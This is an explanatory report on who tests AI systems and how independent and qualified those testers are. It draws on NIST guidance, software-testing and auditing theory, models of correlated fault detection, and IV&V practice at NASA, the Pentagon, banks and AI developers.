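# Who tests AI systems: the independence and qualifications of internal teams, separate testing groups and outside assessors

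## Who tests AI systems, and what the terms mean

Organisations test AI systems to learn what the systems do, how often they fail and whether they suit their intended use. The people who build a system do much of this testing themselves. Some companies also have a separate team of testers who did not help build the system. Outside testers include customers, contractors, nonprofits, certification bodies, government institutes and academic researchers. It matters who does the testing, because testers differ in what they know, what the developer lets them see and what they stand to lose from a bad result. AI testing has no arrangement as settled as financial auditing, in which a licensed outside auditor checks a large company's accounts each year, under rules on what else the auditor may sell to the company.

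People often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups most of the work under the name test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on the subject, has the plainest definitions of these four words.

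### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

Evaluation is the broad term for any documented way of determining whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, which uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure one or more characteristics of the system. Evaluation also includes verification, which checks a system against the specification its builders worked from, and validation, which checks that it meets the needs of a specific use. NIST takes the last two definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management.

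The four can differ widely. Suppose a hospital orders a model that makes hourly estimates of each inpatient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the written specification, the model must flag at least 80% of the patients who later develop sepsis and deliver each estimate within a minute.

The vendor runs the model on the records of 10,000 past patients, of whom 500 developed sepsis. The model flags 1,200 patients, including 410 of the 500 who developed sepsis, so it catches 82% of the cases and about a third of its alarms are right. This is a test because the data and the procedure are fixed, and anyone with the same records could repeat it and get the same numbers.

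Verification compares those numbers with the specification. The model passes because it reached 82%, above the required 80%, and produces its scores in time. The 790 false alarms do not count against it because the specification sets no limit on them.

Validation checks whether the model gives the ward what it needs, a warning early enough to act on. Hospital staff review the 410 correct alarms and find that in 250 of them a doctor had started antibiotics before the model's first alarm. That leaves 160 useful warnings, or 32% of the 500 cases, which is too few for the hospital's needs even though the model meets its specification.

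The hospital's evaluation is everything it considers before deciding: the test scores, the timing of the alarms, and perhaps interviews with nurses about how many false alarms they can tolerate. NIST gives a similar example, in which evaluators first interview users and then benchmark the system against the needs identified in those interviews. The conclusion can also become outdated, because a change in the mix of patients or in the records software can alter the model's performance even if nobody changes the model.

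Computer scientists also use "verification" to mean mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly, but NIST wrote in 2025 that such proof is not generally achievable for large models. Someone verifying an AI system usually estimates a probability from a sample instead. Verification also covers only the points that somebody thought to specify.

The vendor could verify the sepsis model alone, using the specification, but could hardly validate it without the hospital. NIST points out that a developer knows the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

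### The kinds of tester

Eight kinds of people or bodies might test the sepsis model.

| Tester | What they would do with the hospital's model |
|---|---|
| The builders | Measure its accuracy throughout development and fix what they find |
| A separate team at the vendor | Look for faults the builders missed, before release |
| The customer | Try it on the hospital's own wards and patients |
| A paid contractor | Test whatever the vendor or the hospital hires it to test |
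| A nonprofit evaluator | Test it, and models like it, for faults of public concern |
| A certification body | Compare the model, or the vendor's procedures, with a published standard and issue a certificate |
| A government institute | Run it on data that the vendor has never seen |
| A researcher nobody invited | Study the product as sold, or its results in patient records, without asking the vendor |

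Government testing has the longest continuous record of any outside testing in the sources on AI. NIST says its work began in the late 1960s with measuring automated fingerprint identification, and that it has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a recent programme in which developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment on data it keeps hidden, so developers cannot train them on the questions, whether by accident or on purpose. The first tasks are in image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

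Customers often test less than the table suggests. The risk consultant Marks (2026) notes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that an organisation buying a product with AI inside it may receive the vendor's evaluation report and run few tests of its own. Marks says the buyer should still ask whether the vendor's results are evidence about its intended use. For the sepsis model, the vendor's results did not provide that evidence.

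Bogen judges an assessor's independence by whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. This is a better measure than whether the assessor works inside or outside the company. Self-assessment is at the low end of the scale. In the middle is a credible assessor who is reasonably disinterested in the result and checks specific claims or practices. At the high end are impartial investigators who face no restrictions on what they examine or how they describe it. A contractor who lets the vendor decide which version is tested, what questions are asked and whether the report is published belongs well down the scale, despite having a different employer.

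The most independent assessors are not always the best placed to test a system. According to Bogen, self-assessment benefits from direct and privileged access to the organisation and its systems, which outsiders often lack. This access allows a thorough examination, and the process leaves documents for later scrutiny. An uninvited researcher may be free to publish anything but have no way of learning that the sepsis model used a doctor's prescription as an input.

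Any of the eight in the table could do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. In NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the agency's online guidance, red teams consist of outside experts or of staff independent of the people working on the system. Companies do not always use the term so strictly, and NIST complained in the 2025 outline that some common uses in AI conflict with one another and with uses in other fields. Bogen distinguishes two aims that call for different people. Searching for unforeseen harms requires a broad group that is free to use the system in realistic ways. Testing a particular safeguard may go better with a few specialists who know exactly what they want to make the system do and who follow a fixed protocol.

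### Testing a system and auditing an organisation

An audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. Much confusion comes from not saying which is being audited. Bogen contrasts checking whether a company has set up the risk management system required by the EU's AI Act with measuring disparities in an AI system's outcomes, which people could then challenge under civil rights law. The check requires agreed guidelines and a reasonably independent assessor to compare the company's practices with them. The measurement has to establish what the system did, or show that its outputs crossed a threshold.

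An auditor of the sepsis vendor might ask whether the company documented its training data, whether someone other than the lead developer approved the release, and whether hospitals have a way to report failures. The vendor could do well on every point and still sell a model whose warnings come too late. A model may also perform well on the ward today while its vendor has no procedure for catching a fault in next year's version. Someone who relies on a certificate therefore needs to know whether the certifier examined the vendor's procedures, the model's performance, or both. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so conforming to it does not show how accurate any particular model is.

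After years of technology risk assessments, Marks finds that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Organisational audits are especially prone to this failure. His finding is based on one practitioner's experience rather than a measured rate, but it is a fair reason not to accept a process audit as a substitute for a test.

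### What NIST recommends on who should test

American guidance starts with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide for organisations of any size or sector. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and organisations may adopt only the parts they want. On 9 December NIST (2026) announced a draft successor, the SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. The 2023 text is still the latest finished version.

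In the main provision on testers, Measure 1.3 of the *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks that regular assessments involve in-house experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A vendor can therefore meet it using only its own staff from another team. NIST also asks organisations to consult domain experts, users and affected communities, but only as far as their risk tolerance makes necessary, and each organisation sets its own tolerance. The first draft already allowed either inside or outside testers. BSA, a software trade association, quoted a line from that draft under which an independent third party, or experts who were not front-line developers, would "ideally" weigh a system's benefits and risks.

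NIST's reason is that independent review can make testing more effective and can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. NIST gives no evidence with this statement. The reading list for Measure 1.3 in its online guidance includes the US Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on how banks should manage their models and an engineering standard's definition of independent verification and validation. These show that banking and engineering already had such a rule. No title on the list compares independent testers with in-house ones.

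NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes the tasks of everyone involved with an AI system, also says that the people who verify and validate should ideally be distinct from those who test and evaluate. This fits awkwardly with NIST's later 2025 outline, which defines verification and validation as kinds of evaluation and testing as one of the methods for doing them. Under those definitions, a verifier of the sepsis model must either test it or rely on somebody else's test. The sensible reading is probably that whoever produces the measurements should not also decide whether they are good enough.

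A note to one of the framework's diagrams divides the roles differently. As a best practice, NIST separates the people who build or use models from those who verify and validate them. Read strictly, this would prevent the ward's nurses from validating the sepsis model, although the 2025 outline's typical case is an organisation validating a system it has bought. The hospital could follow both by assigning validation to a clinical safety team that does not work with the alarms.

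NIST's Playbook, a companion set of suggested actions that is also voluntary, gives more practical advice. Its governance chapter suggests policies to put development and testing under separate management and to identify and prevent conflicts of interest. It describes one arrangement in which testers report through the risk management function or directly to executives. It also mentions the "three lines of defense" used in some industries, where different teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing, but says small organisations may find this impractical.

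NIST's chapter on measurement, *Measure*, tells organisations to use these separate testing teams and to record how performance changes. Organisations should also examine whether their testing process gives people an incentive to identify risks, and assess the "independence and stature" of the testers. Stature is a useful addition because a team can be independent of the developers but lack the standing to make them change anything. But NIST sets no scale or minimum for either quality, so an organisation that follows the Playbook judges its own testers' independence.

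NIST also sets no qualifications for assessors, such as a degree, examination, licence or period of practice, and leaves certification standards to other bodies. The framework calls for staff and partners to receive training in AI risk management. The Playbook adds questions for an organisation to answer in its own records, including how it decides what skills and experience an assessor needs.

The two later documents have changed little on this point so far. The 2025 outline mentions the position of testers only once, in a list of planned guidance that includes ensuring the "appropriate resourcing, support, and independence of the assessors". It does not define appropriate independence or set qualifications for assessors. At the end of July 2026, the outline was still all NIST had published for this project. Once a full draft exists, NIST plans to submit it to the American committee that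 takes part in international AI standards, and after that expects to have no more influence over the text than any ordinary contributor. Any firm rule on assessors in the eventual standard would come from that process.

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2) and took comments until 6 October. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. According to Marks, the organisation first states what it wants to know, then constructs the measurements, applies them and finally questions the results. He also reports a warning in the draft that a system tuned to do well on a benchmark may do worse in real use. NIST's announcement and abstract cover how to build an evaluation but contain no recommendation on who should carry it out.

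## Why testing is separated from building: the reasoning

NIST advises organisations to involve testers who did not develop the system, but says little about why. The argument predates AI and comes partly from software engineering, where programmers noticed how badly they judged their own programs, and partly from financial auditing, where investors rely on accounts they cannot check. Most of it consists of practitioners' observations and simple mathematical models, which show what could happen when builders test their own work, but only experiments and records can show how often it does.

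### Builders repeat their own assumptions

Glenford Myers, whose textbook *The Art of Software Testing* first appeared in 1979, advised programmers not to test their own programs. One of his reasons applies even to well-intentioned programmers. If they misread the specification, they will probably bring the same misreading to the tests, and the faulty program will pass. The University of Auckland's lecture slides *Myers' testing principles* (2015) include the advice and his reasons.

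The hospital's sepsis model could have ended up with late alarms this way if its builders assumed that it could use antibiotic prescriptions. In their own tests, they would count each late alarm as a success because the patient did have sepsis, and testing on ten times as many patients would give the same flattering result.

Builders may also overlook a wrong result because they know what their code is supposed to do, according to the teaching notes in Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*. Myers's remedy was to write down the exact expected output before running a test. Without that, he explains in an extract published as O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, a tester may accept a plausible wrong answer because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". A builder with no second team can take this precaution with little effort, but it fails if the expected output rests on the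 same misunderstanding as the code.

Gerald Weinberg argued in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) that programmers who see a program as an extension of themselves will, out of pride, try to prove it correct instead of looking for its errors. He drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting beliefs uncomfortable and may dismiss evidence to relieve the discomfort. In a passage quoted in *RISE* (2012), a consultant's review of the book, he wrote that the human eye has an almost endless ability to overlook "what it does not want to see". Groce, a computer scientist at Northern Arizona University, admires the book but describes its evidence, a mixture of anecdotes and partial experiments, as more illustrative than conclusive.

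Weinberg's remedy was for programmers to read one another's code, which many software teams now do routinely. A colleague's review would be enough if the only problem were one person's blind spot, so the case for a separate team or for outsiders needs further reasons.

### Builders gain from a pass

Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs, but a colleague on the same project has the same deadline. He extended the advice to whole organisations because a manager can see testing as making a project less likely to finish on time and within budget. He accepted that organisations find some of their own errors, but thought it more economical to give the job to "an objective, independent party".

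A builder who wants a system to pass can get that result without falsifying anything, by choosing the more favourable of two datasets, stopping testing after a good result, or describing a serious fault as minor. Bad news can also be watered down before it reaches the people who decide. Weinberg described progress reports that managers filtered six or seven times as they passed them upwards, until the final version had no measurable relationship to the original. This is a reason to let testers report directly to executives, which is one of the arrangements in NIST's Playbook.

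In April 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers to account. It received more than 1,400 and used them in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024). In the chapter *Independent Evaluations*, NTIA acknowledged the same concern, that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. It quoted the engineering association IEEE, which called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software.

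Hiring an outsider does not remove the conflict of interest if the outsider depends on the developer's fees. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises the economist Linda DeAngelo's argument about how this could happen in auditing. An audit firm becomes familiar with a client's books, so later audits cost it less than the first. Competition for the contract pushes the firm to pass on those future savings in its opening bid. It might charge $80,000 for a first year's work that costs $100,000 and plan to recover the difference from later audits. The firm loses that money if the client leaves early, so the client can threaten to leave to get a favourable opinion.

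DeAngelo argued that concern for reputation helps keep auditors independent. An audit firm caught pleasing one client could lose all the others, so a firm with many clients has more to lose by cheating for any one of them. She concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that audit costs fall as she assumed. If her argument holds, a small AI evaluator that earns most of its income from two or three developers has less reason to stay independent, because it has few other clients to lose.

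### Outsiders cannot tell a true pass from a favourable one

Suppose 100 vendors sell sepsis models and 20 of the models have a serious fault. A strict tester catches 15 of the faulty models and passes the other 85 models, 5 of which (about 6%) are faulty. A lenient tester passes all 100, 20% of which are faulty. A hospital that sees only the word "passed", and cannot tell which kind of tester issued it, has to assume a risk between 6% and 20%, and the vendor of a sound model gets less credit than it deserves.

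That vendor therefore has its own reason to pay for a tester that hospitals trust. Simunic and Stein describe a similar argument about company accounts, in which honest managers can signal their honesty by buying a costly audit from a credible firm. Investors don't see the details of the audit, so they have to judge it by something they can see, such as the auditor's name. By contrast, NTIA called disclosure of an audit's scope and methods critical to the audit's credibility, especially while AI has no agreed benchmarks. An unknown tester could then earn trust by publishing its methods, if readers know enough to judge them.

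### Detection and reporting

An assessor has to find a problem and then be willing to disclose it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality in these terms, as the market's estimate of the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. This is one of the two most cited definitions, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*. The other, which DeFond and Zhang proposed in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which focuses on the resulting accounts rather than on what the auditor does.

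For testers of AI systems, DeAngelo's definition is the more useful because it comes apart into two numbers:

share of problems disclosed = chance of finding a problem × chance of disclosing it once found

Skill, time and access determine the first number, and independence largely determines the second. The figures in this table are invented to show how the two numbers combine.

| Tester | Finds | Discloses, of those found | Share of all problems disclosed |
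|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Outsider with limited access | 45% | 95% | 43% |
| The same outsider with better access | 70% | 95% | 67% |

The outsider with limited access is almost twice as willing as the company's own testers to disclose what it finds, but the public learns of only three more problems in every hundred. Better access adds another 24, bringing the total to about 67. The public would learn of as many if the company's own testers, who find 80% of the problems, were protected well enough to disclose 83% of what they found. A policy that requires outside testers without addressing their access may therefore achieve very little.

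The last column measures what outsiders learn, not what the company can fix. The insider finds 80 of every 100 problems, and the builders can fix all 80 even if nobody outside hears of them. The better-informed outsider finds only 70. So a company that wants a safer product and a regulator that wants to know the truth about it could reasonably prefer different testers.

In practice, the disclosure rate can also affect the detection rate, because an assessor who would rather not report a fault may not look very hard for it. BSA, the software trade association, told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. If a publication rule raised the insider's disclosure rate from 50% to 95% but cut detection from 80% to 50%, the public would learn of about 48 problems in every hundred instead of 40, while the company would know of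 50 instead of 80. BSA had an interest in the argument, since its members would have to follow such a rule. But NTIA agreed that outside scrutiny "may well be counter-productive" to rigorous self-examination.

A firm with many clients has more to lose from hiding a breach, but Simunic and Stein thought DeAngelo's account was very vague on why such a firm should be any better at discovering one.

### Why two teams miss the same problems

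A company that doubts its testers may add a second team. If each team alone finds 60% of the faults, and the two teams' misses are unrelated, the second will find 60% of whatever the first missed, for a total of 84%. The total is usually lower because some faults are hard for everybody to find.

The mathematics comes from engineers' attempts to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that the versions could fail together more often than they would by chance, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

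Two coins can land tails together more often than independent coins would, even if neither affects the other. In this example, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, so independent coins would both land tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6, which is 0.26, because both coins respond to the same condition. In software, the condition is the difficulty of the input.

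*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the idea to finding faults in a single program. Suppose an invented program has 100 easy faults and 100 hard ones, and a team has a 0.9 chance of finding each easy fault and a 0.3 chance of finding each hard one. On average, the team finds 90 easy faults and 30 hard ones, or 60% of the total, and leaves 10 easy and 70 hard.

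A second team with the same strengths now searches for the remaining faults. It finds 9 of the 10 easy ones but only 21 of the 70 hard ones. Together the two teams have found 150 faults, or 75%, compared with the 84% expected if their misses were independent. A third team of the same kind would raise the total only to about 83%.

Now suppose the second team has the opposite strengths, with a 0.3 chance of finding each fault that was easy for the first team and a 0.9 chance of finding each one that was hard. Of the faults the first team missed, it finds 3 of the 10 easy ones and 63 of the 70 hard ones. Together the two teams find 186 faults, or 93%, which is more than three similar teams would find.

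Let *m* be a team's chance of missing a particular fault. The chance that two similar teams both miss a randomly chosen fault is the average of *m*², which equals the square of the average of *m* plus the variance of *m*. In the example, that is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With two different kinds of team, the covariance of their chances replaces the variance. The covariance is negative when one team does well where the other does badly. In the example, the sum is then 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. Similar teams miss faults independently only if every fault is equally hard to find, and Littlewood and colleagues are certain that this is not true of any real method.

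Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already raised the possibility of doing better than independence by letting the teams writing the programs use different methods. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unlikely for separately written programs, but find it more plausible for fault-finding.

Littlewood and colleagues tried this on data from an earlier laboratory study of railway signalling software. The researchers in that study trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. They then gave 27 checkers and 36 testers two simulated programs with eight planted faults each. One fault was missed by only 15% of the checkers but 94% of the testers, while another was missed by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. From these rates, Littlewood and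 colleagues calculated that two checkers would miss 24.4% of the faults and two testers 30.6%, but a checker and a tester together would miss only 18.9%. That is slightly better than the 20.6% expected if the checker and tester missed faults independently.

Mixing methods is not always better. When they recalculated for a program with a larger share of the faults that testers were good at finding, two testers did marginally better than a pair with one person using each method. Faults also differ in how much harm they do, so a method that finds many may still do little for reliability. The study compared methods among students and included no insiders or outsiders.

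The main lesson is that testers who work for a different employer can still miss the same faults as the developer. An outside laboratory that runs the same public benchmarks as the developer is likely to miss much of what the developer missed, however free it is to publish. Nurses and infection specialists who try the sepsis model on the ward are likely to be less free to publish but more likely to find those faults. In the extreme case, a builder who tests with a mistaken assumption has almost no chance of finding the resulting fault, no matter how often they repeat the test.

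### The case against separation

The most serious objection is that separate testers know less. NTIA acknowledged that insiders benefit from access to relevant material and that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones at the time. The Auckland lecturer challenged Myers further by asking how likely an objective third party is to know what the people who need the program want. A good specification gives outsiders something to check the program against, but someone also has to test the specification.

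Giving outsiders more access is part of the answer. NTIA explained in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* that how much they need depends on the question. A researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs. An evaluator judging what a criminal could do with a stolen language model may need access to its internals, because a thief would have that access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, made this point and suggested following the example of the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

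Such access creates security and privacy risks, so NTIA wanted companies to vet researchers and to monitor and limit what they see. The Alignment Research Center proposed that a laboratory that cannot safely admit outsiders should at least state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. The public would still have to rely on the laboratory's own account of the results.

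Separation can also make builders careless. In The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005), a columnist imagines programmers who take "never test your own work" literally. They hand over programs that do not work, the test team spends its time on silly mistakes, and the complicated errors get through when time runs out. The columnist recommends that programmers keep doing the basic tests. In the invented program with 200 faults, builders and a team with the opposite strengths together find 93% of the faults, but the total falls back to 60% if the builders stop looking because the other team exists.

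A separate team may also find faults late, and a fault found a week before release costs more to repair than one the builders catch on the day they make it. The Auckland lecturer suggests that good internal testing would reveal a threat to the schedule earlier, when it costs less to deal with. This is a reason not to leave all the testing to the end, but separate testers can start by questioning the specification before anyone writes code. NTIA wanted independent evaluation of some systems both before release and continually afterwards. Myers still wanted the builders involved, because he thought the original programmer could fix a fault most efficiently once somebody had found it.

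Weinberg observed that testers whose job is to criticise tend to get on badly with the people they criticise. Builders who resent the testers may explain less to them, so the testers find fewer problems.

Another objection is cost. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American businesses should spend their money on developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* warns of compliance costs and higher barriers for new companies. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three advocacy groups that favor much stricter regulation, share part of this concern. They wrote that frameworks built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the industry's leaders and overburden small businesses.

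NTIA answered in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that rules encouraging robust evaluation could help AI development. It cited testimony to Congress by Rumman Chowdhury, who compared governance to the brakes that let people feel comfortable driving fast. Neither her analogy nor Omaar's statement includes figures, but the model of correlated misses suggests that money would be well spent on a second team with different strengths from the first. With the 200 faults, a second team of the same kind finds 30 more and a team with the opposite strengths finds 66, so at equal wages each extra fault costs the opposite team less than half as much to find.

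NTIA concluded that AI needs both internal and independent evaluation, and that the government should in some circumstances require independent evaluation of systems with a high risk of harming people's safety or rights. In their comments to NTIA, Anthropic had recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI had favoured voluntary commitments on testing. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, wanted companies to be required to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or explain why they had none.

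## Separate testing teams inside an organisation

An organisation can partly separate testing from development without hiring anyone from outside. The testers' independence depends on who they report to, who controls their budget and whether they helped build the system.

### Degrees of separation

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets the syllabus for a common certificate in software testing, describes four degrees of tester independence in its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024). Authors who test their own work have no independence, and colleagues from the same team have some. Testers from elsewhere in the organisation have high independence, and those from outside it have very high independence.

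For most projects, ISTQB recommends combining testers with different degrees of independence. The sepsis vendor's programmers would test each component, a separate team would test the whole system, and people from the business side would decide whether to accept it. ISTQB also describes a "whole team approach", in which everyone shares a workspace and anyone with the skills can test, but warns that safety-critical work may need more separation.

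ISTQB justifies separating testers from authors on the grounds that the two have different biases, so its scale measures only how far the tester is from the author. It gives the same rating to a team that shares a manager with the programmers and a division with its own director and budget, although that difference matters a great deal when the testers have bad news to report.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

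The engineering association IEEE makes a finer distinction in its standard for verification and validation, IEEE 1012, which separates technical, managerial and financial independence. IEEE (2012) defined independent verification and validation (IV&V) in an annex marked "informative", which makes the definition guidance and not a requirement. The current edition, IEEE (2025), sets requirements according to a system's "integrity level", a grade that rises with the harm a failure could cause.

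A committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s explained the same three kinds in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

Technical independence means the testers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where they can. If they have to share the developers' simulator because a second one would cost too much, they should test the simulator first, since a fault in it could hide the same error from both teams.

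Managerial independence means that the testers belong to an organisation separate from the one developing the software. They decide which parts to examine, which methods to use, when to do the work and which problems to pursue. The committee wanted them to present their findings to the developers and senior management at the same time, which gives the developers no chance to soften the findings before senior management hears them.

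Testers are financially independent when someone outside the development organisation controls their budget. Otherwise the developers can divert the money, or the testers may worry that they will.

A team can have technical independence but lack the other two kinds. Suppose the sepsis vendor employs four testers who never worked on the model, write their own scoring program and use patient records that the builders have never seen. They report to the head of the sepsis product, who pays them from the launch budget. They ask for six weeks to compare the time of each alarm with the time of the patient's first antibiotic. The head of product replies that antibiotics are not in the specification and tells them to measure accuracy. When the launch runs over budget, two of the testers are moved to fixing bugs. The remaining two correctly report that the model catches 82% of cases. They have concealed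 no results, but the team never looked for the late alarms, although it had the skill and data to find them.

Outside reviewers may also lack financial independence. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* policy requires an outside reviewer for every very high-risk, complex IT project, but the development organisation pays for the review out of the project's budget, so a project that is short of money has a reason to buy less review. The Malaysian government guidance in JDN's *Section 2.2 Definition of V&V and IV&V* is stricter, requiring all three kinds of independence at every stage of development.

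The National Academies committee described four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Independence from the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Another organisation, which reports to a part of the customer that does not develop the software | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company, but with direction and money from the same office as the developers | Some technical and managerial |
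| Internal | A team in the developer's own company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
| Embedded | A team that works beside the developers, under the same level of management | None beyond its members' own integrity |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The committee thought this form suited systems whose failure could kill people or lose a mission. It also saw advantages in the weaker forms, because internal testers already know the system, which saves time and money, and embedded testers report their findings to the developers fastest. But embedded testers attend the same reviews and use the same checklists as the developers, so they may miss the group's mistakes.

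### NASA

NASA's Shuttle programme combined several of these arrangements. IBM, one of the companies writing the software, had an internal checking team that reported to a different part of the company from its programmers. Two other contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, checked the software for NASA, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing issue, so the programme had a large say in what its checkers examined.

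The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was more independent in one respect, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme partly funded this work. The committee noted that the Air Force and Navy sometimes had the checking contractor report to a group completely outside the programme. In 1993 NASA set up a permanent independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in Fairmont, West Virginia.

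The evidence on what such teams find is mostly testimony. Air Force officials told the committee that independent teams had found errors others would have missed, and that just having a capable team present made developers more careful. The officials did not compare similar projects with and without such a team.

The committee declined to treat the number of errors found as the only measure of a testing team's success. If developers take more care because they expect a check, the testers have fewer errors to find. A low count could therefore come from a team that achieves nothing or from one that has made the developers much better.

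The Air Force also reported that the further the team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. The committee complained that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the checking just when they should expand it.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has stronger legal protection than the Shuttle's checkers had. Congress created the post in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were too lenient with weapons they wanted to buy. Operational testing is closer to validation than to verification, because ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions.

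The services' own test agencies run most of the tests. The director approves the test plans for major programmes, evaluates the results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapons programme cannot move to full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The director's annual reports name programmes and describe their faults, which gives outsiders far more to read than most internal testers provide. But outsiders cannot tell from the reports how many of these faults the services would have reported without the office, so they cannot use them to measure what the office adds.

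In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order exposed a gap in the office's independence. The law protected its reporting line to Congress and its role in production decisions, but the head of the department whose weapons it tests could still halve its staff.

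### Banks

Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost them a great deal before anyone notices. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. These people needed the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence. Influence here resembles the "stature" that NIST asks organisations to assess in their AI testers.

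The Federal Reserve accepted that developers and users might do some validation work best, provided that somebody independent reviewed that work critically.

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model review group approved a new model that one of the bank's investment units wanted for measuring the risk of its credit derivatives. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the trades look safer than they were. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the derivatives that year. In January 2013, the bank's own task force reported that the reviewers had relied mainly on test results from the unit that wanted the model, and that they may have hurried because the unit was pressing for approval.

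The reviewers were separate from the unit, but they did not make their own measurements or resist its timetable. We can't infer from one notorious failure how often bank validators succeed, because banks have little reason to publicise faulty models they catch in time.

### AI companies

Large AI developers set out their internal arrangements in safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes a typical two-stage process in which internal teams carry out both stages.

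The teams first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, and the teams then assess whether these work well enough for training or release to go ahead. Developers may bring in outsiders at either stage, and they decide when to do so and how thorough the outside assessment is.

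The power to delay a release usually belongs to executives. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, internal teams test the models, and a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then makes the decision, which the board can reverse. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

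Separate testing teams inside a company are at best internal arrangements in the committee's sense. The testers can be technically independent if they choose their own methods and did not train the model. They lack full managerial independence because the executives who receive their advice are also responsible for releasing products. The company also sets their budget. Many experts in the field own shares in AI companies, and an employee with shares has a financial stake in the launch regardless of whom they report to.

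Still, internal tests can stop a launch. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model around the beginning of October 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This is better evidence of that than any policy document, but a single case does not show how OpenAI responds to worrying results that fall short of failure.

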